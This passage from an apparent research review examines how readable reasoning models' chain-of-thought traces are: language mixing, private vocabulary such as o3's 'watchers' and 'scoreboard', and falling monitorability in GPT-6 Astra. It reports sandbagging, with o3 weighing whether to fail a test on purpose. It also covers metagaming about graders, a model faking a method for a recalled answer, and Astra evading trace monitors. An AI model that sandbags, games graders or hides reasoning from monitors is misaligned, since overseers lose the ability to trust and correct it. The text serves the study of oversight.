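DeepSeek reports that rewarding language consistency slightly reduces performance, and both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that mixing languages helps a model reason. The evidence for this is limited, and it comes from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, not from R1 itself. The smaller model's language consistency gradually decayed during training without the reward and held steady with it. Its maths results were comparable either way, and its coding results were slightly worse with the reward. So it could apparently perform almost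 as well in one language.

R1-Zero had no such reward, and DeepSeek says its traces are hard to read and occasionally combine English and Chinese. Yet Li and colleagues found mixing on only 10.9% of the Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1, and on none of the English ones. They suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled more freely during training. DeepSeek avoids greedy decoding when it tests such models because it found that the method increases repetition and makes results vary a lot between checkpoints.

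The prompts may also matter. DeepSeek saw mixing particularly when the training prompts came in several languages, so a test that uses one language at a time might not reveal it. Which model looks more mixed also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched far less often than R1, but a larger share of its tokens were outside Chinese (0.82%, against 0.38% for R1).

### Does mixing help the model reason?

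Li and colleagues read through traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and sorted its switches into four patterns:

- Short phrases, where one language is more precise or takes fewer tokens. The model wrote "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is one token, while the two Chinese candidates take two each and are more ambiguous.
- Technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division".
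- Stock phrases of reasoning models, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".
- A complete change of language when the model gets stuck. This happens mostly on harder problems, and the model often fails anyway.

To test whether switching matters, they blocked every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese version of MATH500. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (28 of 500 problems), which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017). They concede that the block itself may have caused some of the drop, because it stops the model from writing the word it would have chosen, and that a model that had learned to work only in Chinese might do better.

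The result reversed on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, where the model did better with English blocked than when it could write freely. Li and colleagues think the model is stronger in Chinese on these problems, which mostly appear in Chinese in its training data, but switches to English out of habit.

They also examined individual switches by comparing complete solutions with and without a switch at a given point. The model made some of these switches itself, and they forced others. They labelled 2,670 such points on Gaokao problems. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was right at 76% of them, turned a wrong answer right at 14% and turned a right answer wrong at 10%. Any small change to a long trace can flip a borderline answer, so some of these flips may be noise.

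A small network that learned to predict which language switches help, and allowed or blocked them as the model solved each problem, raised accuracy by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao set. A test split of the Gaokao set contains only about 24 problems, so the gain there is less than one problem per split.

Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the choice of language matters more than the switching. They tested models distilled from R1 on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and restricted the models to particular scripts. When the question was in Hindi, forcing the model to reason in Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115%. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script did no better than allowing one. For questions in English, French or Chinese, reasoning only in the question's script worked about as well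 as reasoning freely. Tian Xie and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, even found that single-language responses to such puzzles were more accurate.

The same study found more mixing on harder tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. It was highest for prompts in languages other than English and Chinese, and higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities.

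Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that converts the state of each layer into the word closest to it. With Hindi questions, Latin script dominated nearly all the layers, and its share grew with difficulty, as it did in the traces. They conclude that language mixing reflects how the model processes the problem internally. The correlations are high, around 0.9 for Hindi, but they are based on a handful of difficulty levels, and anything else that grows with difficulty would show the same pattern.

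Lin and Jurgens analysed 7,000 traces from 15 models, with questions in 18 languages, and had another model judge the switches. Traces tended to have correct answers when their switches used the right words for the meaning, and wrong answers when their switches read smoothly. The difference between the two qualities was clearest for questions in Burmese, where the switches sounded natural but often used the wrong term. In a larger set of traces from models they had trained further, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These are associations, and a model may switch more because it is struggling.

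Across these studies, switching languages has a modest effect. Some switches help, most do nothing, and a model may gain mainly because it ends up in a language it knows well.

### A newer model from OpenAI

Most of the models in these experiments were open-weight. For closed models, outsiders usually depend on what the developer lets testers see. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, reports figures from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

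That is about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. A trace of 10,000 tokens would contain about 55 of these tokens, compared with one or two for GPT-5. Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as replacements for English ones, and that they are more frequent when the model's reasoning degrades into repetitive loops. The measure leaves out languages written in Latin script, so a French word in an English trace wouldn't count.

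Language mixing didn't fade as OpenAI's models improved, at least up to that model. The rise isn't enough to show that outcome RL caused it, because the two models may also differ in their pretraining data, the traces they learned to imitate and any rewards on the trace.

### Reading a mixed trace as evidence

Anyone who knows both languages, or has the trace translated, can still follow a mixed-language trace. The problem arises when readers skip the part they can't read and guess its meaning.

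Wang and colleagues illustrate mixing with an example similar to the divisibility item. The question is how many of the first 100 positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace begins in English with the step that such numbers are multiples of 60. It switches to Chinese to list them and check that the next one, 120, is over 100, then returns to English for the conclusion that only 60 qualifies. A reader who knows only English could not read this check but would probably guess what it was.

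A guess like that can also be wrong. Suppose a model writes this for the 7-and-11 item:

> 999/7 = 142.7, so 142 multiples of 7. 这道题我见过, 答案是 130. Remove 12. 142 − 12 = 130.

To someone who reads only English, the trace looks like the intended method with one step abbreviated. The Chinese sentence means "I've seen this problem before, the answer is 130," which is evidence that the model recalled the answer and found a subtraction to match. The example is invented, but a search for English phrases such as "seen this" would miss any real case like it. Researchers do rely on such searches. DeepSeek tracked the growth of reflection in R1-Zero by counting ten English words, including "wait" and "mistake", so its count leaves out any reflection in Chinese.

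Translation can create the opposite error. Suppose the model counts correctly but writes 7 的因数有 142 个 where it should have written 倍数 for "multiples". The sentence is fluent Chinese for "7 has 142 factors", which is absurd. A judge that checks the translated steps would mark the reasoning as unsound, although the model uses 142 correctly in the next line. Lin and Jurgens's Burmese results suggest that such slips do happen, at least in languages that models handle less well. A careful reader would therefore check whether the later arithmetic depends on the wrong word before rejecting the method.

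A language model can read both languages, so it judges mixed text better than a person who reads only one, but its judgement isn't fully reliable either. Lin and Jurgens compared their judge's fluency ratings with existing scores for a set of mixed-language texts and found a correlation of 0.45. Any mixed trace also loses marks for legibility under the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, so a low grade may mean only that the trace needs translating.

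A tester who wants a trace in one language could also block the other language while the model works. This is worse than translating the trace afterwards, because blocking a language changes the attempt that the trace describes. With English blocked, QwQ-32B-Preview solved a net 28 fewer problems, so its Chinese-only traces do not show how it reached its usual score.

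## Nonsense words and private vocabulary in traces

A reader who doesn't know Chinese can have a mixed-language trace translated, but translation doesn't help when the trace breaks off into fragments of code or the model uses an English word with a private meaning.

Published examples come in three kinds. Stray nonsense tokens are words or symbols unrelated to the problem. In semantic drift, ordinary words gradually take on unusual meanings during training. Compressed shorthand drops or abbreviates words without changing what they mean. The invented traces below show each kind on the divisibility item.

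| Kind | Trace | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stray nonsense | 142 multiples of 7. Lantern parchment overlap. 12 are multiples of 77. 130. | Skip the second sentence |
| Semantic drift | 142 multiples of 7. 12 are tenants. 130. | Find out that this model writes "tenants" for numbers also divisible by 11 |
| Compressed shorthand | 999/7→142, /77→12, so 130 | Fill in the missing words |

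Drift is probably the worst of these for a benchmark reader, because a reader who skipped "12 are tenants" as nonsense would miss a real step and wrongly conclude that the model never dealt with the overlap.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe a harder-to-spot problem they call encoded reasoning, in which the trace looks readable but its steps conceal information. Drift can have the same effect on a reader without any concealment.

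*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of odd text and suggests removing the odd words to tell some of them apart. Removing them should greatly reduce accuracy if they belong to a new and more efficient language, but have little or no effect if they are "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for useless by-products. Spandrels are plausible because outcome RL reinforces every token in a successful rollout, useful or not. Filler might also help a model try a new approach when it is stuck. The other three candidates are deliberate concealment, natural drift and conflict between different parts of the model.

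### "Marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers"

The best-known odd traces come from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. On one chemistry question, o3 began with sensible remarks about a ring-shaped molecule but soon wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade." In other traces it repeated "overshadow", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times.

These words are common in o3's traces. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and his colleagues compared word frequencies in the traces with ordinary web text and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent on GPQA questions. 1a3orn had suspected the published examples were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew the suggestion after seeing such figures.

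It is less clear whether the words do anything. nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gave o3 a string of eight odd words it often uses and asked it to think until it had worked out what they meant. The model treated the string as a puzzle, counting letters and trying ciphers. It then began repeating the words over and over, without ever mentioning that it was producing the same kind of text it was trying to explain. Another user found that o3 ignored such words in a prompt but commented on random words put in their place.

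Both results suggest that o3 has learned to ignore this vocabulary. Schoen objects that o3 writes its trace in a separate channel from its conversation with the user, so its failure to explain a word to the user doesn't show that it can't use the word in its reasoning.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, gives evidence of drift in checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The post examines "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or monitoring that happens outside the task's scenario. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario.

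Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are obviously out of place. They also show that o3 uses "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, loosely. In five tests of deceptive behaviour, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception or evaluation but sometimes in passages about topics such as mine safety.

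This kind of drift could mislead someone reading benchmark traces. Suppose a model wrote this for the divisibility item:

> About 129.9. Scoreboard takes whole numbers. 130.

If "scoreboard" means the answer key, the model has shaped an estimate to fit the expected format. A reader who searched the trace for "guess" or "grader" would find neither word and might dismiss "scoreboard" as stray.

Some of the strange wording is easier to understand from context. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen quotes a passage, apparently from before o3's safety training, in which the model considers failing a test on purpose. It introduces one point with "But bigger vantage:" and another with "But overshadow parted illusions:". The second phrase is followed by a fairly clear argument that ChatGPT normally scores well, so a low score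 would take cunning. Replacing that phrase with "But more importantly" would probably not change the meaning.

### Training small models to write nonsense

OpenAI hasn't released o3's weights, so outsiders can't repeat its training with one thing changed. A team in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tried something similar on a small scale and published the results in January 2026 as *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. They used GRPO to further train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, typically with five rollouts per question. Most questions came from GSM8K. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, graded the readability of the traces from 0 to 100.

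A high sampling temperature during training produced nonsense most effectively. A language model gives every possible next token a probability p. Sampling at temperature T replaces each p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 therefore raises the probability of unlikely tokens.

Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 0.99, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.01, each with a probability of one in a million. At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the model writes an irrelevant token 1% of the time. At T = 1.5, the weight of each irrelevant token rises to 0.0001. Their combined weight is then 1, compared with 0.993 for the sensible token, so the model writes an irrelevant token about half the time. At T = 1.3, it does so about 20% of the time.

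The SPAR team tried temperatures from 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5, with a small extra reward for varied output, accuracy on GSM8K rose or held steady in several runs while the traces filled with odd tokens. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, the team saw little or no nonsense. In one trace, the model worked out how long a girl would need to save for an $800 phone, with $240 from trading in her old one and $80 a week from babysitting. It wrote that $800 − $240 = $560 and that $560 / $80 = 7 weeks, between scraps such as "MethodInfo" and "sidebar" and characters from several scripts.

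In almost all the examples, the steps that led to the answer were still in plain English. The nonsense sometimes replaced unimportant words. In a trace about planting six walnut trees beside four existing ones, the model wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees", where "FFFFFF" replaces "I". It later wrote "cents = 4 + 6 = 10", where "cents" is odd but the sum is still correct.

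Sampling noise doesn't fully explain the nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 problems from the larger Big-Math collection, a model trained at temperature 1.5 still wrote some nonsense when the team sampled it at the normal temperature of 1. The team doesn't know why this run didn't need the extra reward for variety. They suggest that the model first became more certain of its next token, which kept the nonsense rare, and then slowly learned to carry on after it.

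Several odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean", appeared in runs with different random seeds. The model couldn't explain them when asked.

In some runs, the SPAR team also rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point, a change that DeepSeek penalised in R1-Zero. The model usually earned this reward by solving the problem legibly and then adding hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. At a temperature of 0.3, models with the same reward often stayed readable throughout.

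These results have several limitations. The team acknowledges that a temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic. It also degrades the final answer, whereas in the worrying cases only the trace degrades. The problems the models were given were easy. The models had also learned to reason by imitating R1, whose traces DeepSeek had cleaned up, so the experiments can't show what a model would do without that training.

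The SPAR team also judged the nonsense useless mostly by reading it. They cite a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in which deleting the illegible parts of R1's traces greatly reduced accuracy. The illegible text may have helped R1 reach correct answers, or R1 may cope badly with an edited trace unlike anything it would have written. The team describes a better test, suggested by Fabien Roger, in which one copy of the original model learns from the full traces and another from traces with the nonsense deleted. If the first copy does better, the nonsense was useful.

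One commenter on the post expects models to eventually start using the nonsense already in their traces, because using it sometimes would earn more reward than always ignoring it. The SPAR runs were too short to rule this out.

### Pressure to be brief

A length limit seems a more likely route to a private code, because a model that must solve a problem in fewer tokens has a reason to pack more into each one. The SPAR team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with Big-Math problems and this reward:

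reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α × |length − budget|

Here α is a scaling factor, and the prompt told the model its budget. In a short run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, responses to the 10-token problems shrank to about 270 tokens, still far over budget. Accuracy was 86.5% on those problems and 88.8% with the larger budget. Given 500 tokens, the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space.

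After 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculation. In one problem, A runs a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds. B therefore takes 25 seconds and runs 8 metres a second, so A wins by 56 metres. In a response almost exactly 50 tokens long, the model wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, stated twice that the result was 14 metres, and gave that answer.

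Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies a gap of a few tokens when five attempts differ only in length.

A gentler version, which allowed a tolerance around the budget and tightened the limits gradually, cut responses to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The team found no compressed reasoning that worked but that a person couldn't read. The short traces were generally legible, although the model tended to plan its calculations in the trace and carry them out in the final response, so someone who read only the traces would have missed the working.

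Forcing a model to write more than it needs may be riskier. A commenter on the SPAR post trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter. A penalty that held them near 1,000 tokens produced increasingly strange language, and a target of about 1,600 produced complete gibberish. The traces looked normal with a target of around 600 tokens and a wide tolerance. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote.

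Real shorthand does occur in larger models. 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Late in its traces, the model dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog". DeepSeek had penalised long traces during training, so the shorthand might look like the start of a more efficient language.

The abbreviations did not save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and when 1a3orn wrote out the abbreviations in a 92-token passage, it shrank to 89. In another trace, the Chinese for "don't know either" had a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically. 1a3orn concludes that the models are copying the way people write hurried notes. That seems right for these cases, and it means a patient reader can still follow them.

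### Whether outcome RL makes traces unreadable by default

In exchanges on LessWrong, Schoen has argued with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist about whether outcome RL makes traces unreadable unless a developer intervenes. Schoen's argument has roughly four steps:

1. A reward for right answers does nothing to hold words to their usual meanings, so their use will wander, as human languages do when groups lose contact.
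2. o3's vocabulary did wander, before any safety training.
3. Where other models write readable traces, the developer may have cleaned them up, sometimes in ways that outsiders can't see.
4. Outcome RL without any clean-up should therefore be expected to cause drift that hampers a human reader.

Schoen doesn't claim that models invent whole new languages, and he thinks that simple remedies probably exist. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist don't claim that models stay perfectly readable whatever the training. nostalgebraist thinks that nobody has much evidence about what makes traces more or less legible, and that legibility probably depends on details of the training set-up and the starting model.

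On the first step, 1a3orn replies that English already offers fine shades of meaning, such as the difference between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one, so a model gains little by giving these words private senses. 1a3orn also points to research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has. This is a reason to doubt that a private language would help a model, but a model's language can drift even when the drift doesn't help.

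In a comment on the same post, Schoen cites evidence from outside OpenAI, a report by Meta on its open-weight coding model CWM. Meta's researchers observed that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but can increase again later when some successful gibberish rollouts are reinforced, especially on long software engineering tasks. This shows that outcome reward can sustain nonsense in an unrelated family of models, but not that it changes what words mean.

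The second step is the best supported, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured the change across checkpoints. It is less clear how far the result generalizes beyond one family of models. Excerpts from GPT-5's traces also contain "marinade" and "illusions", but 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. If so, the excerpts aren't independent evidence.

nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and others, and found nothing as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. So odd language isn't necessary for high performance. That doesn't settle whether it is the default, since a developer could get both performance and readable traces by intervening.

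Schoen and nostalgebraist do agree that the long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" in the released o3 probably came from safety training. Checkpoints from before that training already used unusual words, but repeated them in this way far less often. Schoen was surprised, having assumed that capabilities training caused the loops. OpenAI's safety training method includes supervised fine-tuning on traces, so it acts on them directly. The most widely quoted o3 passages are therefore poor evidence about outcome RL.

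Later training can also remove content from a trace. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in 54.9% of o3's responses to one test about falsifying logs at the end of the reinforcement learning they studied, and in 2.7% once the model was deployed. They don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

On the third step, DeepSeek-R1 is a clear case of clean-up, because its developers rewrote its starting examples and added a language reward. For Gemini and Grok, Schoen says that outsiders don't know what pressure the developers put on the traces, so the traces' readability is no evidence either way. nostalgebraist answers that an argument can't be proved wrong if every unreadable model counts in its favour and every readable one is explained by hidden clean-up.

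DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the clean-up, so comparing it with R1 should help show what the clean-up did. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read, but nostalgebraist recalls them as much more readable than o3's. In Jose's tests, R1-Zero scored 4.59 for illegibility, against 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the models distilled from R1. If these scores are right, the clean-up made surprisingly little difference to R1's legibility.

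But nostalgebraist suspects that a badly configured server caused the nonsense in Jose's R1 examples, and found that R1 wrote long but fluent traces on GPQA when set up properly. Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the readable traces had come from providers running a compressed copy of the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist checked Jose's code and found that the requests had in practice all gone to a single provider, which apparently ran a compressed copy itself. nostalgebraist then repeated the experiment with other providers and has since cited the result as stronger evidence for the original suspicion.

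Measurements of how readable an open model's traces are can depend on who runs the model. A tester who finds gibberish in the traces should run the model on a second server before attributing it to training.

1a3orn proposes instead that traces are readable because the data a model learns from before reinforcement learning dictate its style. Developers often include reasoning traces in mid-training, a stage between ordinary pretraining and the later fine-tuning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment on this with Olmo-3-7B. The mid-training data contained 148,607 traces, and 82.5% of them opened with "Okay". The researchers edited the data so that "Chicken" replaced "Okay" as the opening word.

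After training on the edited data, the model began to deliberate when a paragraph opened with "Chicken". In the middle of a sentence or in a definition, the word still meant a bird or food. Data alone can thus give a word a private use without erasing its ordinary meaning. This supports 1a3orn's claim that starting data can set the style, but it doesn't show that the style would survive long outcome RL training.

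### What Anthropic's models show

Anthropic's Claude models write unusually plain traces, and each side has cited them as evidence. According to nostalgebraist's account of the company's statements, Anthropic used to apply reinforcement learning directly to traces but didn't do so for Claude 4.5 or later models. The newer models still learned to imitate the older models' traces before their own reinforcement learning.

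nostalgebraist reads this as support for the importance of a good start. If outcome RL always made traces unreadable without direct pressure, the newer Claude models should have become harder to read, and they didn't. Schoen reads the same history as evidence of pressure. The traces that the newer models imitated came from models trained to write them well, and rewards on the final answer may have spilled over into the trace as well.

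The statement about Claude 4.5 and later models also needs qualifying. Anthropic may have intended to leave the traces alone, but errors exposed some of them to the reward in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Schoen takes these errors as a reason to put more weight on pressure. nostalgebraist doubts that showing a grader some traces, without telling it to judge them, would keep a model readable when OpenAI's deliberate training on o3's traces apparently made them worse.

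The Claude models can't settle the question, because the good start that nostalgebraist points to came partly from training on traces. At most, they suggest that a model with readable habits can keep them through a good deal of outcome RL. They offer little evidence about models that never had such habits.

### Observations that would favour each side

The most useful evidence would be a series of checkpoints from a large model trained with no pressure on its traces during reinforcement learning, whose developer documented every reward and every set of traces the model learned from. Readers could track how the meanings of common words change, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for "watchers". Steady drift in these meanings across several unrelated families of models would favour Schoen's view. Traces that stayed close to ordinary English through as much reinforcement learning as o3 received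 would favour the view of 1a3orn and nostalgebraist.

A developer could also start one copy of a model on traces in plain English and another on traces in the style of o3, then train both with the same outcome reward. If each copy kept its style, the starting data would be the main cause of the private vocabulary. If the plain-English copy drifted towards private vocabulary anyway, the reward would be the more likely cause. The Olmo experiment already changes the starting data in a controlled way, which suggests that this part of the test is feasible on an open model.

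Neither result would show whether the odd words help the model reason. To test that, researchers would need to rewrite the odd passages in plain English and let the model continue. Schoen says that in Jose's work this sometimes restored the performance lost by deleting the passages. If it generally does, the passages have a meaning that people can recover, and a reader who treated them as noise would miss some of the reasoning.

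## How much reasoning gets written down, from long traces to short ones

A trace with an odd vocabulary is hard to read, but the reader can at least see that something is there, whereas nobody can decode reasoning that a model never wrote down. Outcome RL made traces much longer in its best-documented case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. OpenAI's newest models have moved toward shorter traces, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can answer many questions after a short trace or none.

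### How R1-Zero's traces grew

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's average response grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model also began to re-check its steps, drop an approach partway and try another. In DeepSeek's best-known example, R1-Zero was squaring both sides of an equation when it broke off with "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation.

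A small calculation shows how rewarding right answers can produce this. Suppose a model makes an error in 30% of its attempts at a problem, and a re-check catches and fixes half of those errors. Attempts without a check are then right 70% of the time, and attempts with one 85%. If half the rollouts in a large group include a check, the mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.42. After normalization, rollouts with a check get an average advantage of +0.18 and the others −0.18, so training makes checking more common and traces get longer. The extra length doesn't reduce the reward until a response reaches the length cap.

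R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate, so the reward is the most likely cause of the growth in trace length. It is less clear whether the reward created the habit of checking. Base models learn to predict text in which people write "wait" and correct themselves, so outcome RL may only have made an existing habit common.

### Several approaches in one trace

Exploration helps the model, but it leaves abandoned approaches in the text beside the one that produced the answer. An exploring model might write this for the divisibility item:

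> 1000 × 1/7 × 10/11 = 129.87, so about 130. Let me count. 142 multiples of 7, 90 multiples of 11, 142 − 90 = 52. Wait, far too low. Only remove numbers divisible by both. 999/77 = 12.97, so 12. 142 − 12 = 130. Good, that matches.

The trace contains an estimate, a wrong subtraction and the intended method, which comes last and gives 130. The model rejected 52 because of the estimate and may have stopped at 130 for the same reason, so the intended method may not fully explain the answer. If the model had miscounted the multiples of 77 as 13 and reached 129, it might have kept looking until something gave 130. But a careful mathematician would also use a rough estimate as a check.

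A grader who checks only whether the intended method appears somewhere in a trace will find it more often in longer traces, but its presence doesn't mean that it produced the answer. Suppose each approach a model tries has an independent 20% chance of being the intended one. The intended method then appears in 20% of traces with one approach, 67% of traces with five, and 89% of traces with ten.

A tester can find out more by editing one approach at a time and letting the model continue. In the example, the tester could change the count of 12 to 13 and see whether the model accepts 129, or delete the estimate and see whether the model still rejects 52. This takes several runs for each item.

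The clutter is also useful, because a tidier trace would have left out the estimate, which is the only sign that the model had a target number before it counted.

### More room to write during training

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the maximum response length during training affects how much a reader can learn from a model's responses. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for 400 steps on maths problems, with the maximum set at 4,096, 6,144 or 8,192 tokens. The table shows the g-mean² scores after training.

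| Cap during training | Average | Maths questions | Code questions | Science questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Models with more room to write scored lower, even though they solved slightly more problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra room encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

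The cap on length may also push a model toward shorter traces, even when the reward ignores the trace, because an attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer earns no reward for accuracy. Two developers who both reward only the final answer could therefore get traces of quite different lengths if their caps differ.

The evidence comes from one very small model, and most of the drop is on code. The gap between 0.36 and 0.34 is too small to mean much given how noisy the scores are, and random guessing would score at least 0.25. The fall to 0.29 is more persuasive, mainly because the maths and code scores both decline at every step.

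This result is compatible with the finding by Guan and colleagues that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, because the two concern different kinds of length. Guan and colleagues varied how long a finished model reasons when it answers, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise deals with test-time compute, the amount of computing a finished model spends on a question. When one model reasons for longer, it writes more text in which a hint can come up, whereas a looser cap during training produces a different model that behaves differently.

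Longer traces cost more, however. In earlier OpenAI research, reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so a company that answers millions of requests has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger model and its shorter trace.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

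In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. The accompanying system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

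OpenAI measures this with recall, the share of misbehaviour that a reader catches. The system card, which the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes at length, gives results for different readers. One sees the prompt and the trace, another sees the model's actions and outputs, and a "full-context" reader sees all of these. Recall does not penalise false alarms, so these figures are not comparable with g-mean² scores.

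Full-context monitorability was lower for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths. Astra also uses fewer reasoning tokens than Sol, which gives a reader less evidence. But shorter traces probably don't explain the whole gap, because it persisted between outputs of equal length.

Monitorability declined unevenly, staying almost perfect in some tests and closely matching Sol's in others. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* attributes the decline to tests where a model might have a reason not to show its reasoning, such as those on destructive actions. It also suggests that monitorability depends on whether the task requires a trace. That probably matters more for ordinary benchmark items, since a model has no obvious reason to hide how it counted multiples of 7.

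OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to avoid detection, and much of its concern rests on those tests. But it found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is moderately reassuring for anyone reading traces on hard mathematics, where the model still has to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not reverse the trend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests the new model is better than the earlier Astra at evading monitors that read its trace.

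Shorter traces can still be informative. Anwar and colleagues took a model whose traces had become less monitorable through compression, and improved monitorability with their extra training stage, which rewards traces that help predict the output. Because this method rewards the trace directly, the result doesn't show that rewarding correct answers would have the same effect.

### Solving problems without a trace

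No-trace ability is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning first. As this ability improves, the model can leave more steps out of its traces.

A slightly longer version of the divisibility item shows what a reader loses. How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11 or 13? The intended method starts with the 142 multiples of 7, then subtracts the 12 multiples of 77 and the 10 multiples of 91. This subtracts any number divisible by 7, 11 and 13 twice, so those numbers have to be added back once. The smallest is 1,001, so there are none to add back, and the answer is 120.

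A model that needs to write out each count would probably show whether it considered 1,001. A model that can do most of this in a single step might write only "142 − 22 = 120", and its trace would be the same whether it had checked for the overlap or forgotten it. Changing the limit to 2,000 would expose the difference, because the correct answer is then 240 and a model that forgot the overlap would get 239.

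Researchers often express no-trace ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated Astra's no-trace horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a similar estimate for a wider range of tasks. The researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from their earlier project, *Think Fast*. In 31 of them, the model has to answer in a single pass through the network. They put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that no-trace horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

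The range is wide because the tests have become too easy. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, while the same post puts the number for GPT-5.5 at 4. Researchers usually estimate a horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve, for example:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 98% of 10-minute tasks. If b is 2, the horizon is about 70 minutes, but if b is 1, it is about 8 hours. Determining which value of b is right requires data on longer tasks that the model often fails.

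Astra's gains were clearest on tasks that require serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. These included the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and n-hop look-up, where a model has to follow a chain of references. Earlier models most needed a trace on problems like these.

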